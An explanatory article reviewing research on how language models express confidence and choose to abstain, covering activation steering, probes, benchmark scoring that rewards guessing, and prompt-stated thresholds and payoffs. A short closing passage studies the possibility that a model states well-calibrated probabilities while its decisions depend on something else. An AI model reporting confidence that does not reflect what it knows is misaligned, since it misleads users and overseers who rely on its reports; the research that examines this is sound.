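Researchers first gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions and measured its confidence from the token probabilities, rescaled to improve calibration. It got 63.7% right. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. Its confidence in the first round was a much better predictor of abstention than the difficulty of the question. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%.

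The abstentions were not well targeted, though. They cut the number of wrong answers from 363 to 134, but also cut right answers from 637 to 300. If GPT-4o would otherwise have given the same answers as before, about 60% of the answers it withheld were correct. This may be partly because the prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, so GPT-4o could have abstained because it judged every option wrong rather than because it was unsure.

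For the causal test, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose activations they could change. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the activations over 25 questions where the model strongly favoured an answer over abstaining, then subtracted the average over 25 questions where the margin was small. Adding this difference to the activations on 500 other questions should raise the model's confidence, and subtracting it should lower confidence.

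The model abstained 28.2% of the time with no push, 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence, and 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute about 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real options, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into decisions.

This is strong evidence that the activations the researchers changed control abstention, but weaker evidence that those activations represent the model's chance of being right. The researchers chose the 50 questions partly by the probability the model gave to abstaining, so the difference between the two groups may include a direct tendency to abstain. Their measure of shifted confidence also includes the probability of the abstain option, which largely determines whether the model abstains. A cleaner test would compute the difference from questions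 asked without an option to abstain.

### Confidence decoded from activations

Kumaran and colleagues also asked each of four models to rate its confidence in its earlier answer in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But for all four models, the ratings helped predict when the model would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. Stated confidence can therefore contain information about a model's decisions that its token probabilities don't capture.

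To see where both measures come from, the researchers trained probes (simple statistical models) to predict each one from Gemma's activations just before it answered. The probes explained 58% of the variation in token-based confidence and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. Neither measure captured all the information about confidence that the probes found.

Gemma's reports left out some information about its confidence, but this experiment gives no sign that its activations distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its token probabilities did. A probe on the activations separated the two with an area under the ROC curve of 0.59, while the token probabilities reached 0.62.

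That result comes from one model and a simple kind of probe. Orgad and colleagues reported in 2025 that activations carry extra information about errors. Such findings are hard to interpret as evidence of dishonesty, because researchers train these probes on answers already labelled right or wrong, and Yamin and colleagues note that the labels bring in outside information. A successful probe shows that the activations contain a useful pattern, but the model may not use it to produce its answer.

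### Whether grading teaches models to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that models fail to say when they don't know an answer because of how developers grade them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) present a revised version of the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a two-part explanation of why models state falsehoods. First, a base model learns to predict text, and some facts appear too rarely in that text to learn. Under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Second, later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks use number-right scoring, which rewards guessing over abstaining, so developers who choose models by accuracy will tend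 to choose models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues tested this reasoning with a simple method for reducing errors, using 4,326 short factual questions without listed options. The model answers each question twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives accuracy when the prompt doesn't mention scoring. When the prompt states a scoring rule equivalent to deducting one point for each error, the table gives the share of right answers minus the share of wrong answers.

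| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Right minus wrong, rule stated | The same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score under the stated penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, so Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", where the evaluator tells the model how errors and abstentions will be scored.

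When the prompt told Claude Opus 4.5 never to abstain, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. Blind guesses are rarely right on questions without listed options, so the model probably had a fair amount of partial knowledge about the questions it had declined to answer. In the political survey, by contrast, people who had said "don't know" then guessed no better than chance.

The experiment shows which methods a score would favour, but it doesn't show that accuracy scores caused existing models to guess. To test that, researchers would need to train or select otherwise similar models under different scoring rules. Developers also don't aim for accuracy alone. Kalai and colleagues give the example of GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors than OpenAI's earlier o4-mini, though o4-mini is slightly more accurate.

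OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that some questions have no available answer, however capable the model. This responds to another objection, that guessing will matter less as models learn more. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering, which is a practical weakness in their proposal. Even a model that follows stated rules perfectly would still have to judge how serious an error would be in an ordinary conversation.

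### How often leading models guess

Some prominent benchmarks now penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models, has a test of factual knowledge called *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and does not penalize abstaining. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it among the nine tests in the firm's main index, so guessing can now lower a model's headline score.

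The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. The rest are partial answers and abstentions. In late October and November 2026, the rates for leading models varied enormously:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
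| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |

The firm published the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in its November article on OpenAI's second place in its index, and the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 in its October article on Gemini 4 Carbon.

These rates can reverse a ranking based on correct answers alone. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, with a net score of 48, got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Claude knew or correctly guessed more answers, but Gemini scored higher because it made far fewer errors. If each error subtracted three points instead of one, Gemini's lead would grow from 6 points to about 32.

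Net scores have also risen since November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test and reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero. Scores rose even though version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. It is too early to credit the new scoring, since models' knowledge has also grown over the past year.

A wrong answer in this test may come from misinformation instead of a guess, and both raise the hallucination rate equally. An evaluator would need each model's probabilities to tell them apart. The wide range of rates also suggests that accuracy benchmarks only partly explain guessing, because all these developers face much the same public benchmarks.

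### Following a stated threshold

Kalai and colleagues found that their four models abstained more when the prompt stated a higher threshold. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than if they had abstained every time, because they answered too many questions they were likely to get wrong.

More abstention alone does not show that a model is applying a probability threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a threshold, and stated how many points it would get for abstaining. In half the conditions, the prompt also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 factual questions.

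| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Including the line greatly changed how often the models abstained, but the value of the threshold hardly mattered. They abstained almost as often when the prompt asked for much less certainty, so the 92% alone doesn't show that they were being suitably cautious.

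The results with the added line may still fit the models' beliefs, because a model that considers nearly all its answers less than 50% likely to be correct should abstain on nearly all of them at any of these thresholds. This can't explain the results without the line, where models abstained less often as the threshold rose. On up to 40% of the questions for one model, no fixed belief could explain the decisions, such as abstaining at a threshold of 50% but answering at 75%.

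Moon also ran a test in which the models did not have to judge their own chances of being correct. The prompt gave a model its earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. For example, a model told that its answer had an 80% chance of being correct should give it when the threshold is 50% and abstain when the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it perfectly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037.

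Two larger models did better on this measure, with Qwen3-14B at 0.46 and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 at 0.31. But when they judged their own answers with the added line in the prompt, they abstained only about 3 percentage points more often when the threshold was raised from 50% to 90%. A model may be able to compare two numbers in a prompt without using its own uncertainty in the same way.

Software could use that uncertainty better. Moon measured the probability each small model gave to its own answer being true, recalibrated it using questions with known answers, and had software apply the threshold. As the threshold rose from 50% to 75% and then 90%, the share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% and then 4%, and accuracy on them rose from 71% to 89%. But the method depended on suitable calibration data. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to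 another set about lesser-known facts, it did worse at the 75% threshold than abstaining every time.

### Stated payoffs and what models do with them

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) use a prompt that asks for the model's confidence, states the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and lists principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. When the model abstains, they ask for its best guess to check whether it withheld a right or wrong answer.

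The score for how well a model chooses when to abstain is the share of wrong answers it withholds minus the share of right answers it withholds. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than abstaining at random. On average, the prompt scored 28.7% higher than software that withheld the same number of answers, starting with those in which the model had stated the least confidence. The prompt scored 78% higher for Llama 3 8B and 16% higher for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but 8% lower for GPT-5 mini.

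Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini. The threshold column below shows when a model maximizing its expected points should answer. We can use GPT-5 mini's published error rates to calculate the share of questions it answered.

| Points for right, wrong, abstaining | Answer if the probability exceeds | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 70% | About 69% | 41.8% |
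| 100, −1, 0.4 | 1.4% | About 75% | 44.5% |
| 1, −100, 0.4 | 99.4% | About 69% | 42.5% |
| 1, −1, 40 | Never | About 43% | 28.5% |

Making the penalty for errors 100 times larger had almost no effect. With 42.5% of its answers wrong, the model would have lost an average of about 42 points per answer, while each abstention would have earned 0.4. A reward of 40 points for abstaining had more effect, but the model still answered about 43% of the questions, even though a correct answer earned only one point.

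GPT-5 mini therefore responded to the payoffs without maximizing them. Mentioning a reward for abstaining may work mainly as a hint that abstaining is acceptable. An evaluator can't assume that the model answered because it was more than 70% sure, even when the stated payoffs make 70% the right threshold for answering.

### Scoring rules in prompts and in training

A scoring rule in a prompt gives a model no real incentive, because the model's parameters stay the same whether or not it follows the rule. The rule can affect the answer only through its wording. Yamin and colleagues tested such a rule by telling models that their reported probabilities would be scored by squared error. The probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question. Perhaps these models were already reporting as honestly as they could, or perhaps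 they ignored the rule, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Training with a scoring rule changes the model, making high-scoring replies more likely whether or not the prompt mentions the rule. In their reward experiments, Wang and colleagues improved stated probabilities by training on proper scores. This kind of incentive is much closer to the one human examinees face than a sentence about points in the prompt is.

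Training a model to follow different rules on request is harder. Moon trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to answer or abstain at stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 50%, the trained model answered 31% of the questions. At 30%, a threshold it hadn't seen in training, it should have answered at least as many but answered only 17%. A version trained on four thresholds did answer more questions at lower thresholds (64% at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%). But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt at the 75% threshold made this version answer 93% of the questions.

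A similar experiment on Qwen2.5-7B went better. At a 75% threshold not used in training, the trained model scored higher than it would have by always abstaining. Moon also cites Mohamadi and colleagues, who found in 2025 that when a single model was given the penalty in its prompt, it responded only weakly. Separate models, each trained for one fixed penalty, did well when the penalty was high. It may therefore be easier to train a model to have one level of caution than to train it to adjust that level.

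Even successful training on a proper score does not guarantee honesty. The reward depends on how well the stated probabilities fit the correct answers, and the trainer has no separate record of the model's beliefs to compare them with. A model might learn to state well-calibrated probabilities while its decisions continue to depend on something else. Developers could check for this by running Yamin and colleagues' tests before and after training. If the stated probabilities became better calibrated but the decisions still added as much information about the truth beyond what the probabilities provided, training would not have made the probabilities a fuller account of what the model knows.
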